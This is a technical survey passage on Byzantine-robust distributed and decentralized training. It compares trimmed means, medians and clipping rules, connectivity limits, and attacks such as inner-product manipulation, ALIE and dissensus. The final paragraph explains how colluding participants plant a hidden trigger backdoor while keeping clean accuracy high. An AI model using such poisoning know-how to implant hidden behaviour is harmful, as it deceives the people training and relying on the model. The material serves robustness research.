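*Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) applies trimming to optimization problems in which each agent has its own cost function and the agents try to minimize a combined cost. In one version of its algorithm, the agents drop the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest gradients and use the rest. Early theory of this kind covered models with a single parameter. A later algorithm, ByRDiE, handles many parameters but updates them one at a time, so one pass over a model with $d$ parameters takes $d$ rounds of communication.

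Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, update all parameters in one round. The name stands for Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent. Let $K$ count a node's own model and those of its neighbours. For each parameter $k$, node $i$ drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest of its neighbours' values. Let $C_{i,k}$ be the set of neighbours whose values remain. The node averages these values with its own and then takes a training step:

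$$y_{i,k}^t = \frac{1}{K-2b}\Big(x_{i,k}^t + \sum_{j \in C_{i,k}} x_{j,k}^t\Big), \qquad x_i^{t+1} = y_i^t - \eta_t\, g_i(x_i^t)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient over all of node $i$'s data, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. As in resilient consensus, a node never discards its own value.

Each node needs at least $2b+1$ neighbours, so that at least one neighbour's value is left after trimming. This is demanding because $b$ must be at least the number of Byzantine nodes in the whole network. With 20 attackers among 100 nodes, every node would need at least 41 neighbours. The 20-node network of Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues has two attackers, so the theory would require $b=2$, which is more than their trim rate gives.

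The network must also stay connected after trimming. Fang and colleagues define this condition using reduced graphs, which are formed by removing all Byzantine nodes with their links, then any $b$ further incoming links from each honest node. Every reduced graph must contain at least $b+1$ nodes from which information can reach all the others. The two groups of ten fail this test for $b=1$, because removing each node's link to its partner separates the groups.

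There is no known efficient way to check the condition. Fang and colleagues found that random networks often satisfy it if every node has more than $2b$ neighbours. Their experiments used 50 nodes and linked each pair with probability 0.5, which gives a node about 24 neighbours on average. They trimmed with $b=2$ or $b=4$.

The proof rewrites each aggregation as a weighted average of honest values only, with weights that vary between rounds and parameters. This works because a Byzantine value can survive trimming only if at least one honest value was dropped at each end. The Byzantine value lies between those two honest values, so it equals a weighted average of them. Under the condition on reduced graphs, multiplying the weight matrices of many successive rounds gives a matrix with nearly identical rows, so all honest nodes end up with nearly the same mixture of honest values.

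### What BRIDGE guarantees

The honest nodes' models converge to a common model, and their distance from it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt d/t$. This part of the theorem requires the condition on the network and bounded gradients that change smoothly. It doesn't require IID data or a convex loss.

Convergence to a good model requires more. For IID data and a strongly convex loss, the distance from the best possible model falls roughly as $(\log t)/t$ until it reaches a floor of order

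$$\sqrt{\frac{d \sum_i a_i^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples per node and $a_i$ is the weight that honest node $i$'s data effectively receive. The weights add up to 1 but are unknown. If 18 honest nodes have equal weights, $\sum a_i^2$ is 1/18, and cooperation reduces this error by a factor of 4.2 compared with training alone. If the weight is concentrated equally on three of them, the factor is only 1.7. Robustness thus has a statistical cost, since ordinary decentralized training without attackers would use everyone's data fully.

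For non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks, Fang and colleagues assume that the loss is bowl-shaped in a sufficiently large region around each stationary point and that training starts inside one of these regions. They also define a version of BRIDGE that uses the coordinate-wise median and needs neither $b$ nor a minimum number of neighbours, but they prove these guarantees only for the trimmed mean.

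The rates are little help in estimating how many rounds a real network needs, because the constants are enormous. The bound on the initial disagreement is proportional to $\mu^{t/\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the number of reduced graphs times the number of honest nodes. In a network of 20 nodes, two of them Byzantine, with eight neighbours per node and $b = 2$, each of the 18 honest nodes has at least six honest neighbours, so there are at least 15 ways to remove two of its links. That makes at least $15^{18}$ reduced graphs, and $\nu$ is over $10^{22}$. The bound therefore takes more than $10^{22}$ rounds to shrink by a factor $\mu$, which is itself only just below 1. The nodes may agree far sooner, but the theorem shows only that they agree eventually, not that they do so within a realistic training run.

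He et al. similarly object that proofs for trimmed means without a server are only asymptotic, assume densely connected honest nodes, and give no evidence that cooperation beats training alone. The last objection is too strong for BRIDGE with IID data, where cooperation gives a lower error floor than training alone unless one node has all the weight.

### Why training can be slow

BRIDGE converges sublinearly, so each halving of the error takes more rounds than the one before. If the error is proportional to $1/t$, it halves between rounds 100 and 200, and the next halving takes another 200 rounds. The sublinear rate comes from the shrinking learning rate, not from trimming. Ordinary decentralized gradient descent also shrinks its learning rate to reach exact agreement.

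The network causes another delay. On a ring of 20 nodes with two neighbours each, information takes ten rounds to reach the opposite side under any rule, and averaging takes longer. He et al. use a "dumbbell" network, two fully connected groups joined by a single link, whose spectral gap is 0.0154. Gossip averaging on this network needs 149 rounds to guarantee a hundredfold reduction in the consensus distance. Adding one more random link between the groups raises the gap to 0.0286 and cuts this to 80 rounds. Since these figures apply to plain averaging without attackers, a slow run on a sparse network is not in itself evidence against the median or the trimmed mean. A fair test compares them with gossip averaging on the same network.

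Discarding values adds random error. Suppose a node combines nine models, its own and eight others, and their values for a parameter have independent, normally distributed noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average has variance $\sigma^2/9$, or about $0.111\sigma^2$, and the median has about $0.166\sigma^2$, so the median of nine models is about as precise as the average of six. The trimmed mean's variance lies in between. For five models, it is $0.227\sigma^2$ with $b=1$, compared with $0.200\sigma^2$ for the average and $0.287\sigma^2$ for the median.

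The median's extra variance slows training moderately. When noise is the main obstacle, the number of rounds needed to average it out grows roughly in proportion to the variance, so taking the median of nine models instead of their average would require about 50% more rounds. For normal noise, the increase never exceeds 57%, however many models a node combines, and for noise with frequent extreme values, the median can be more precise than the average. Extra variance alone is therefore unlikely to explain training that takes several times as long.

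Bias is a more serious problem, because further rounds do not remove it. Unlike gossip averaging, local trimming can shift the network's mean. For example, if five honest nodes in a ring hold the values 0, 0, 5, 0 and 0, and each takes the median of its own value and its two neighbours' values, all five hold 0 after one round. They agree faster than they would with gossip averaging, but on 0 instead of the true mean of 1.

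BRIDGE can tolerate the unknown weights $a_i$ when data are IID, because every node's expected loss then has the same minimizer and any weighting of honest nodes gives a reasonable answer. With heterogeneous data, different weights correspond to different training objectives, so trimming may lead the nodes to agree on a model that is best for only some of them.

### Two cliques and one attacker

Some networks defeat every rule. He and colleagues prove this with two cliques, A and B, in which all nodes are linked to each other. One link joins the cliques, and a single Byzantine node has one link to each. Every honest node holds 0 or 1, and the aim is to find the average. All nodes in A hold 0. Now compare two cases:

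1. All nodes in B also hold 0, so the true average is 0. The Byzantine node sends A the messages that a clique like B would send if its nodes held 1.
2. All nodes in B hold 1, so the true average is 0.5. The Byzantine node sends A the messages of a clique whose nodes hold 0.

In both cases, the nodes in A receive messages that appear to come from two cliques, one holding 0 and the other holding 1. The nodes in A cannot tell which clique is real, so they must produce the same output in both cases. That output is wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

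With 100 nodes in each clique, the attacker is one node out of 201 and has two of the network's 9,903 links. Every honest node has a large honest majority among its neighbours. The attack works because honest information passes between the cliques over a single link, and the attacker can imitate that link. He et al. therefore recommend adding random links to sparse networks.

The argument assumes that nodes have no trusted list of participants. If every node had a verified identity and signed its messages, one attacker could not imitate 100 nodes. He et al. reject this solution for general networks because it requires globally known identities and, in their view, too much communication.

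### How many attackers a network can tolerate

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, turn this kind of argument into a numerical limit. It uses the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ of the network of honest nodes. To compute it, write a matrix with each node's number of honest neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each pair of linked nodes and 0 elsewhere. For a connected network, $\mu_2$ is the smallest eigenvalue above zero. If each honest node has at most $f$ Byzantine neighbours and all links have equal weight, a guarantee based on $\mu_2$ and $f$ is possible only if

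$$2f < \mu_2$$

The proof uses three equal-sized cliques, $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$. Each node also has $k$ links to each of the other two cliques. One clique is Byzantine, but the honest nodes do not know which.

1. Suppose that all nodes in $C_1$ hold $x$, those in $C_2$ report $x$ and those in $C_3$ report $y$. If $C_3$ is the Byzantine clique, the honest nodes already agree on the correct average, and a rule that always reduces the error must leave $C_1$ at $x$.
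2. If $C_2$ is Byzantine instead, $C_1$ receives the same messages. It must therefore stay at $x$ in this case too.
3. Now let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be honest, holding $x$ and $y$. The nodes in $C_3$ report $x$ to $C_1$ and $y$ to $C_2$. By the previous steps neither clique moves, and they never agree.

The honest part of this network has $\mu_2 = 2k$, exactly at the limit. With 100 nodes per clique and $k=1$, each honest node has 100 honest neighbours and one Byzantine neighbour, but agreement is still impossible. Adding honest neighbours within a clique does not help, because they bring no information from outside it.

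The table applies the limit to networks of 20 honest nodes, to which attackers are then attached. The number of rounds is for gossip averaging without attackers, using the same weights as earlier.

| Links among the 20 honest nodes | Honest neighbours per node | Rounds to reduce consensus distance a hundredfold | $\mu_2$ | Largest $f$ with $2f < \mu_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 70 | 0.10 | 0 |
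| Two cliques of ten, one link between them | 9 or 10 | 149 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Two cliques of ten, each node linked to a partner | 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Ring with links to the nearest eight | 8 | 7 | 2.69 | 1 |
| All nodes linked | 19 | 1 | 20 | 9 |

The limit is a worst case over all networks with the same $\mu_2$, so a particular network may tolerate more. For the two cliques with partner links, however, a direct argument shows that no rule can do better. If all the nodes in group B were attackers, each honest node would have just one Byzantine neighbour, and group A would have to ignore B and stay at 0. Since A cannot rule this out, it must also stay at 0 when B is honest. The stalemate in the earlier example would therefore occur under any rule that protects every node against one Byzantine neighbour, not just trimming, because each node has only one link to the other group.

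When every pair of honest nodes is linked, $\mu_2$ equals the number of honest nodes, so fewer than a third of all nodes may be Byzantine. Yang and colleagues trace this threshold to the original Byzantine generals problem. With a server, the median tolerates any share below half. The threshold is lower without a server because an attacker can send contradictory messages to different neighbours, instead of a single message to the server each round.

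### Adding differences instead of averaging models

Gaucher and colleagues argue against robustly averaging neighbours' models. In a sparse network with heterogeneous data, the average of a neighbourhood is a biased estimate of the network's average, and a robust rule doesn't correct that. They propose that a node keep its own model as the starting point and apply the robust rule to the differences between its model and its neighbours':

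$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - \eta\, F\big(\{x_i^t - x_j^t : j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}\big)$$

In this formula, $\eta$ is the step size for communication, and $F$ approximates the sum of the differences from honest neighbours. If $F$ were the exact sum over all neighbours and none were Byzantine, this would be gossip averaging, which preserves the mean. The error bound for $F$ depends on the size of the differences from honest neighbours, so it shrinks as their models become more alike.

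For the coordinate-wise median, the median of the differences is the node's own value minus the median of its neighbours' values, so using differences only moves the node part of the way towards that median. The same holds for the trimmed mean. In the stalemate between the two groups, the median difference is zero, so no node moves. Replacing the rule as well has a larger effect. Gaucher and colleagues' preferred rule clips long differences, shortening any that are longer than the $2f$-th longest to that length. A distant honest neighbour then usually keeps a limited influence, whereas the median might ignore it. The rule has a guarantee if $4f < \mu_2$, which is within a factor of two of the limit. In the table, this condition allows four Byzantine neighbours per node when all honest nodes are linked, but none on the ring with eight neighbours.

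Bias can still build up. Let $\delta$ be $4f/\mu_2$ for this rule, and let $\gamma'$ be $\mu_2$ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix, a variant of the spectral gap. Each round multiplies the consensus distance by at most $1-\gamma'(1-\delta)$. It also moves the honest mean, by a squared distance of up to $\gamma'\delta$ times the current consensus distance. Over many rounds the total squared movement can reach

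$$\frac{4\delta}{\gamma'(1-\delta)^2}$$

times the initial consensus distance. For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma' = 0.3$, one round can move the mean by about a quarter of the initial spread (the square root of the consensus distance), while the bound for many rounds is about twice the spread. The nodes may then agree almost perfectly on a model that is further from the original mean than their own models were.

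Communicating more often can still improve training. For one round of communication per training step, Gaucher and colleagues prove an error floor of order $\zeta^2/\gamma'^2$, omitting factors of $1-\delta$. With roughly $1/\gamma'$ rounds per step, the floor falls to order $\delta\zeta^2/\gamma'$. The bias from attacks remains, but differences between the nodes contribute less to the error.

ClippedGossip, the rule of He and colleagues, also clips differences, and its proof requires only that the honest nodes form a connected network and that the attackers' weight is small compared with $\gamma^2$. However, the proof uses the clipping radius

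$$\tau_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta_i}\sum_{j \text{ honest}} W_{ij}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the total weight of node $i$'s Byzantine neighbours. To compute this, a node would have to know which neighbours are honest, and in that case it could simply ignore the others. Gaucher and colleagues call this information inaccessible and point out that the radius He and colleagues use in experiments has no theoretical support. He and colleagues report that their practical radius is slightly smaller than the theoretical one and that small changes to it make little difference.

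Yang and Ghaderi (2024) had already raised the same objection in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*. In their rule, a node first removes the most distant models, up to the largest weight attackers could have, and then computes the clipping radius from the rest. This needs only an upper bound on the attackers' weight, much as the trimmed mean needs $b$. But the error bound is weaker than ClippedGossip's, because it depends on the most distant honest neighbour rather than on a weighted average over honest neighbours.

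### Agreeing on the inputs

Another approach is to make all nodes aggregate the same models. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, notes that honest nodes that filter locally may exclude different participants and so compute different results. In Gillespie's system, nodes pass on signed contributions until they all hold the same set, and each then applies the same deterministic rule. If a participant signs two different contributions for one round, the two signatures prove it, and every node that receives this proof permanently excludes that participant.

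This prevents the attacker from sending contradictory models undetected, and the three-clique proof assumes the attacker can do so. Gillespie tested a prototype with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine, and the honest nodes obtained byte-identical results. But the system requires verified identities, and contributions must travel through the whole network before nodes aggregate them, so a sparse network still causes delay. The system also guarantees only identical results. Their accuracy depends on the aggregation rule, and an attacker that sends every node the same plausible but harmful model does not violate the protocol.

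## Inner-product manipulation: the theorem and the attack

The proofs about a single aggregation limit how far attackers can move the result, but training also depends on the direction of that movement. Gradient descent changes a model $x$ to $x - \eta R$, where $R$ is the combined gradient. If $g$ is the true gradient, a small step changes the loss by about $-\eta\langle g, R\rangle$, where the inner product $\langle g, R\rangle$ is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The step lowers the loss when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative, which means $R$ points away from $g$.

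If a proof guarantees that $R$ is within distance $\Delta$ of the gradient $g$, their inner product is at least $\lVert g\rVert(\lVert g\rVert - \Delta)$, which is positive when the gradient is longer than $\Delta$. When the gradient is shorter than $\Delta$, the guarantee allows a step in the wrong direction. For example, with $g = 0.1$ and $\Delta = 0.3$, it allows $R = -0.2$.

Inner-product manipulation (IPM) exploits this gap. *Fall of Empires*, which introduced the attack, argues that the earlier distance bounds are not enough, though it does not dispute them. It proposes a different test of robustness, in which the inner product of $g$ with the expected result must never be negative.

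### The theorem for the median

The theorem concerns a server that combines $K = 2f+1$ gradients, so the attackers are one short of a majority. The honest gradients are random, with the same expectation $g$ and a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$ in every parameter. If every entry of $g$ satisfies

$$|g_j| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K-f-1}},$$

then the attackers can choose gradients for which $\langle g, \mathbb{E}[\text{median}]\rangle$ is negative. The proof uses order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size:

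1. The median treats each parameter separately, so it is enough to show how attackers reverse one of them. Suppose $g_j$ is positive.
2. All $f$ attackers send values below the smallest honest value. They take the first $f$ places in the sorted list, so the median, in place $f+1$, is the smallest honest value.
3. The smallest of $n$ numbers is at least $s/\sqrt{n-1}$ below their average, where $s$ is their standard deviation. With $n = K-f$ honest values, this puts the expected median at or below $g_j - \sigma/\sqrt{K-f-1}$.
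4. Under the theorem's condition, this is negative. If $g_j$ is negative, the attackers send values above the largest honest one instead.

*Fall of Empires* illustrates this with three honest values, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the parameter moves the wrong way. A single attacker sending −4 would stop it from moving, since the median of −4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 is 0.

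Step 3 is correct for any fixed list of numbers, but the proof applies it to expectations, where it can fail. With $K = 3$ and normally distributed noise, the smaller of the two honest values is on average 0.56σ below the mean, not σ as the proof requires. The theorem can also fail for larger $K$ if the noise is skewed. Suppose each honest value is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. For $K = 5$ the condition holds, because the mean of 0.1 is less than $0.3/\sqrt 2 = 0.21$. But no honest value is negative, so the median can't be negative either.

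The theorem therefore needs a further assumption about the noise. Normal noise with at least three honest participants is sufficient, but the theorem's condition on $|g_j|$ is then stricter than necessary. With 13 honest participants, the condition is $|g_j| < 0.29σ$, but the smallest of 13 normal values is on average 1.67σ below the mean, so the attack can reverse much larger gradients.

### Why the attack gets easier near an optimum

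As training approaches an optimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise does not, because each participant still computes its gradient from a small random batch of examples. Eventually $|g_j|$ falls below any fixed multiple of σ, and the attack starts to work.

Training does not have to collapse, however. Suppose attackers always know the right direction and can shift the result by $c\sigma$ against it. A parameter still moves towards the optimum when its gradient is larger than $c\sigma$, and moves away when its gradient is smaller. It therefore hovers where its gradient is about $c\sigma$. For the loss $x^2/2$, whose gradient is $x$, that is a distance of about $c\sigma$ from the optimum. This leaves an error floor, which can be lowered by reducing the noise. Making batches four times as large halves $\sigma$, and momentum also reduces it by averaging a participant's gradients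 over many rounds.

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, find the same weakness in many earlier convergence proofs. These proofs rely on a condition of the form

$$c^2\, \mathbb{E}\lVert G - g\rVert^2 < \lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $G$ is one honest gradient and $c$ here depends on the rule, $K$ and $f$. Near an optimum, the right side goes to zero but the left side usually doesn't. If honest participants add random noise to protect their privacy, no rule can satisfy the condition everywhere. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore require it only where the gradient is longer than some value $\eta_0$, and prove that training reaches a point where the gradient is about that short.

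The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the experiments, models often reached reasonable accuracy even when the weaker version did not hold, which suggests that the attacks tested were not the worst possible.

### The experiment with 12 attackers among 25

*Fall of Empires* tests the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. A server combines gradients from 25 participants, each computed from 50 images, to train a network with four convolutional layers. After some epochs of normal training, 12 randomly chosen participants send $-\varepsilon$ times the average of the other 13 gradients. Each result is an average over ten runs.

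The experiment used four values of ε. The median failed at both positive values, 0.1 and 10. Training stopped making progress at ε = 0 and succeeded at ε = −10.

The sorted list explains all four results. Take a parameter for which the honest average $\bar g$ is positive, and let $v_{\min}$ be its smallest honest value. With 12 identical malicious values and ε ≥ 0, the median is exactly

$$\max(-\varepsilon \bar g,\; v_{\min}).$$

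For ε = 10, this is usually $v_{\min}$ or a strongly negative value. For ε = 0.1, it is $-0.1\bar g$ whenever at least one honest value is lower, so training runs backwards at a tenth of its normal speed. For ε = 0, a parameter moves only if all 13 honest gradients have the same sign, which happens for about one parameter in 4,096 if the gradients are mostly noise. For ε = −10, the attackers send ten times the honest average, which pushes in the right direction, so success in this case is not evidence of robustness.

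The result depends heavily on the number of attackers, 12 out of 25, which is the largest possible minority. With 12 attackers, the median is the smallest of 13 honest values, on average 1.67σ below the mean. With six attackers, or 24%, the median is the seventh smallest of 19 honest values, only about 0.4σ below the mean. The experiment therefore shows that a local honest majority does not guarantee progress, but it does not show how the median performs when a quarter of the values are malicious.

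It also helps explain why the median did well in Yin and colleagues' earlier experiment, where the attacker flipped labels. *Fall of Empires* argues that flipped labels probably produce malicious values on both sides of the honest ones, so they partly cancel. An effective attack puts them all on the side opposite the honest average.

### Two attackers among eight neighbours

Now take a node that combines gradients from eight neighbours, two of them Byzantine. For one parameter, the six honest values are normally distributed with mean $g > 0$ and standard deviation σ. In sorted order, their expected distances from $g$ are

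$$-1.27\sigma,\; -0.64\sigma,\; -0.20\sigma,\; 0.20\sigma,\; 0.64\sigma,\; 1.27\sigma.$$

Both attackers send values below all six. The median of the eight values is then halfway between the second and third honest ones:

$$g - \frac{0.64 + 0.20}{2}\,\sigma \approx g - 0.42\sigma$$

A trimmed mean with $b = 2$ drops the two malicious values and the two largest honest ones. It averages the remaining four:

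$$g + \frac{-1.27 - 0.64 - 0.20 + 0.20}{4}\,\sigma \approx g - 0.48\sigma$$

The expected result has the wrong sign only if $g$ is smaller than this shift. If $g = \sigma$, the median still moves the parameter the right way, at 58% of the normal speed. If $g = 0.1\sigma$, it moves the parameter the wrong way at more than three times the normal speed.

The shift is about as large as ordinary random error, since the average of six honest gradients has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt 6 \approx 0.41\sigma$ even without attackers. Unlike random error, the shift does not cancel over many rounds if the attackers know the true direction.

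Such attackers can raise the total loss without reversing every entry of the gradient. Suppose one entry of $g$ is $2\sigma$ and the other 199 are $0.1\sigma$. The inner product with the expected median is the sum of $g_j^2 - 0.42\sigma|g_j|$ over all 200 entries, which is about $-3.2\sigma^2$. The large entry keeps its sign, but the small ones reverse and together outweigh it. The attack can therefore succeed even when the theorem's condition that every entry of $g$ be small does not hold.

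IPM in its usual form is weaker than this because it opposes the honest average of the current round instead of the true gradient. For $g = 0.1\sigma$, noise gives the average of six gradients the wrong sign in 40% of rounds, and the attackers then push in the right direction. Over many rounds, the median's mean step is $0.018\sigma$, which is still in the right direction but less than a fifth of $g$. Attackers with access to all honest data could avoid this by computing the gradient over the whole dataset.

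The table gives both effects for different numbers of attackers. The last column applies when $g$ is much smaller than σ and the attackers oppose each round's honest average with a large ε.

| Attackers | Shift of the median | Shift of the trimmed mean, $b = f$ | Median's mean step under ordinary IPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.18σ | 0.23σ | $0.63g$ |
| 2 of 8 | 0.42σ | 0.48σ | $0.18g$ |
| 3 of 8 | 0.83σ | 0.83σ | $-0.48g$ |
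| 12 of 25 | 1.67σ | 1.67σ | $-3.8g$ |

Ordinary IPM slows learning with two attackers among eight and reverses the direction of the update with three. Against two attackers, the trimmed mean with $b = 2$ keeps only $0.07g$, slightly less than the median.

Two attackers among eight and six among 25 both shift the median by about 0.4σ, so having few neighbours does not in itself make the shift larger. Small neighbourhoods are dangerous because some of them contain three or four attackers by chance.

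### What a larger ε changes

Once the malicious values are below all the honest ones, raising ε further does not change the median or a trimmed mean with $b \ge f$, but it still shifts a plain average or a trimmed mean with $b < f$.

To see the difference, take six honest values, −0.6, −0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1, whose average is 0.2. Two attackers each send $-0.2\varepsilon$.

| ε | Median | Trimmed mean, $b=2$ | Trimmed mean, $b=1$ | Plain average |
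|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.32 | −0.35 |
| 100 | −0.10 | −0.13 | −3.32 | −4.85 |

For small ε, the plain average is the closest of the four to the honest average. The median and the trimmed mean with $b = 2$ are less accurate there, but they limit the damage at large ε.

For the plain average, the effect follows from a formula. If $f$ of $K$ participants send $-\varepsilon$ times the honest average, the result is

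$$\frac{K - f(1+\varepsilon)}{K}$$

times the honest average. As Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues note, the sign changes when ε exceeds $K/f - 1$. They chose their two values of ε, 0.5 and 100, to lie on either side of this threshold. The threshold is 9 for their server with two attackers among 20 participants, but only 3 for a node with two attackers among eight neighbours.

Their trim rate of 0.1 gives a node that receives eight models a trim count $b$ of at most 1, so if two of its neighbours are Byzantine, ε = 100 ruins its trimmed mean. This happens because $b$ is less than $f$, not because trimming itself is weak.

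ε affects other rules differently. Krum selects the single gradient that is closest to its nearest neighbours. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 11 attackers among 25, small values of ε defeated Krum, as did ε = 1, but large values did not. Attackers who send identical gradients close to the honest ones look like a tight cluster to Krum, while distant ones are easy to reject. An attacker who does not know which rule the nodes use therefore has no single best ε.

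### Sending models instead of gradients

IPM assumes a server that receives gradients. He and colleagues list three differences in a network without a server: attackers may not be connected to the same honest nodes, nodes exchange models instead of gradients, and weighted gossip averages replace the overall average.

The first difference makes the strength of the attack vary from node to node. In a ring of 20 nodes, each linked to its nearest eight, two attackers shift the median by 0.42σ at honest nodes linked to both of them and by 0.18σ at honest nodes linked to one. If the attackers are side by side, six honest nodes are linked to both, two to one, and ten to neither. If the attackers are opposite each other, 16 honest nodes are linked to one and two to neither.

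The attack has a different effect when nodes send models. Suppose a parameter starts a round at 0.500 at every node, and training raises it to 0.502 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between nodes. To oppose the training step with ε = 1, an attacker should send 0.498, which is as far below the starting value as the honest average is above it. If it instead multiplies the whole model by −1, it sends −0.502.

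This is far outside the honest spread. Even ε = 0.5 gives −0.251, about 150 standard deviations below the honest average. Setting ε to 0.5 or 100 therefore has the same effect on the median of eight values. Two attackers lower the median by 0.42 × 0.005 = 0.0021, from 0.502 to 0.4999, which cancels the training step.

But now suppose training should lower the parameter from 0.500 to 0.498. The attackers again send a large negative value, and the median falls to 0.4959, which is the direction training should move it. Applied to models, IPM pulls positive parameters down and negative ones up, whatever the gradient, so it opposes training only for parameters that need to move away from zero. An experiment that applies the formula to models therefore tests robustness to extreme values more than it tests the weakness that the theorem describes.

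The attack does much more damage to a plain average. With ε = 0.5 and two attackers among eight, each round multiplies the honest average by 0.625, so a parameter of 0.502 falls to 0.314. Every parameter keeps its sign but shrinks by more than a third. On a server with two attackers among 20, the reduction is 15%.

Attackers can shift the aggregate further when honest nodes disagree, so slow agreement makes each aggregation more vulnerable. The σ in these calculations is the spread of all the honest values that a node receives, including differences left from earlier rounds. If those differences have twice the standard deviation of the training noise and are independent of it, the total spread is $\sqrt{1 + 4} \approx 2.2$ times that of the noise, and two attackers among eight can shift the median by 0.94 noise standard deviations instead of 0.42.

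### The dissensus attack

To adapt IPM to networks, He and colleagues designed an attack on agreement. Their dissensus attack works against gossip averaging's pull towards the neighbours. A Byzantine node $j$ sends its honest neighbour $i$ the model

$$x_j = x_i - \varepsilon_i\, \frac{\sum_{k} W_{ik}(x_k - x_i)}{\sum_{l} W_{il}}$$

where $k$ runs over node $i$'s honest neighbours and $l$ over its Byzantine ones. The numerator is the step that node $i$ would take towards its honest neighbours. The attackers send a step in the opposite direction, scaled up to make up for their smaller total weight. If $\varepsilon_i = 1$, the two steps cancel and gossip averaging leaves node $i$ where it was. If $\varepsilon_i$ is larger, the node moves away from its honest neighbours.

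For example, suppose a node holds 1.0 and has six honest neighbours, which hold 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 (an average of 1.6), and two Byzantine neighbours. All weights are equal. With $\varepsilon_i = 1$, each attacker sends $1.0 - 6 \times 0.6/2 = -0.8$. The average of all nine values is then 1.0, so averaging leaves the node where it started. The median is 1.4, compared with 1.6 without the attackers, and a trimmed mean with $b = 2$ gives 1.36. Both rules still move the node towards its honest neighbours, though more slowly than without the attack. A bigger obstacle to agreement under these rules is the stalemate between weakly linked groups, which can occur without any attacker.

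Dissensus attackers must know the models of each target's honest neighbours and send each target a different model. He and colleagues compare dissensus with an earlier "zero-sum" attack, which makes the models in a neighbourhood add up to zero. With equal weights, the zero-sum attack is the same as IPM applied to models, at the threshold where a plain average changes sign. Its malicious models may be far from the honest ones, whereas dissensus models stay close to the target's own model when the nodes nearly agree.

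He et al. also state that dissensus has no effect in a fully connected network. Their proof shows only that the attackers' changes sum to zero over all honest nodes, which leaves the network's mean unchanged. With $\varepsilon_i = 1$, each honest node in such a network still keeps its current model, so the nodes never agree. This form of the attack does fail when there is a server, because all participants receive the same combined model.

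Gaucher and colleagues derive dissensus differently, as the small disturbance that most increases disagreement between linked honest nodes in the next round. They call this short-sighted, since nodes communicate over many rounds. Their own attack, spectral heterogeneity, maximises disagreement many rounds later. It uses the eigenvector for the algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$. The signs of the eigenvector's entries divide the network into two weakly linked parts, which the attackers push in opposite directions. On MNIST, this attack did more damage than dissensus or ALIE to three of the four rules they tested. The four rules did not include the median or the coordinate-wise trimmed mean.

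### How ALIE differs

"A Little Is Enough" (ALIE) is the other standard attack of this kind. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) still uses IPM and ALIE as its two tests of a trimmed mean on a server. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) tested BRIDGE, which has no server, on MNIST with heterogeneous data and five attackers among 26 nodes. BRIDGE's accuracy stayed near 10% under both attacks.

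ALIE attackers stay close to the honest average and count on honest outliers to complete a majority. With $K$ participants, a majority is $\lfloor K/2\rfloor + 1$, so $f$ attackers are short by

$$s = \lfloor K/2\rfloor + 1 - f.$$

Baruch and colleagues choose the largest $z$ for which the normal distribution function $\Phi(z)$ is below $(K-s)/K$. Every attacker then sends the honest mean plus $z$ standard deviations. If about $s$ honest values lie further out, they and the malicious values form a majority on that side, and the median moves to the malicious value.

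This works best when the attackers are almost a majority. For 24 attackers among 50 participants, $s$ is only 2, and $z$ is 1.75. For two attackers among eight, $s$ is 3 and $z$ falls to 0.32. The formula used by He and colleagues, $(K-f-s)/(K-f)$, counts only honest participants. It gives $z = 0$ for two attackers among eight, so the attackers would just send the honest average. Cajaraville-Aboy and colleagues avoid this by fixing $z$ at 0.5.

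In a single round, ALIE can't shift the median of eight values further than IPM with a large ε does, because values beyond all the honest ones already have the largest possible effect. With many participants, modest values can achieve the same shift. If 20% of participants are attackers and all send values more than 0.32σ above the honest mean, the median moves to 0.32σ above that mean, where 62.5% of honest values are below it. More extreme values don't move the median any further, and they make the attackers easier to detect.

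The same calculation shows how plain averaging can be the better choice under ALIE. If those 20% send values one standard deviation above the mean, they shift the average by only 0.2σ. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with these settings, Baruch and colleagues measured 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Under ALIE, accuracy dropped by 28% with plain averaging and by 45% with their nearest-to-median version of the trimmed mean.

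Attackers can also use small changes to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen pattern. In another test by Baruch and colleagues, 12 of 51 participants trained the model to label any image with a bright square in one corner as a 0. They kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the honest mean. Under the trimmed mean, the MNIST model classified 95.3% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 96.1% without an attack. But it gave the attackers' label to every image with the square. Under plain averaging, the model gave that label to 36.9% of them. Measuring accuracy only on ordinary images would therefore not reveal the backdoor.

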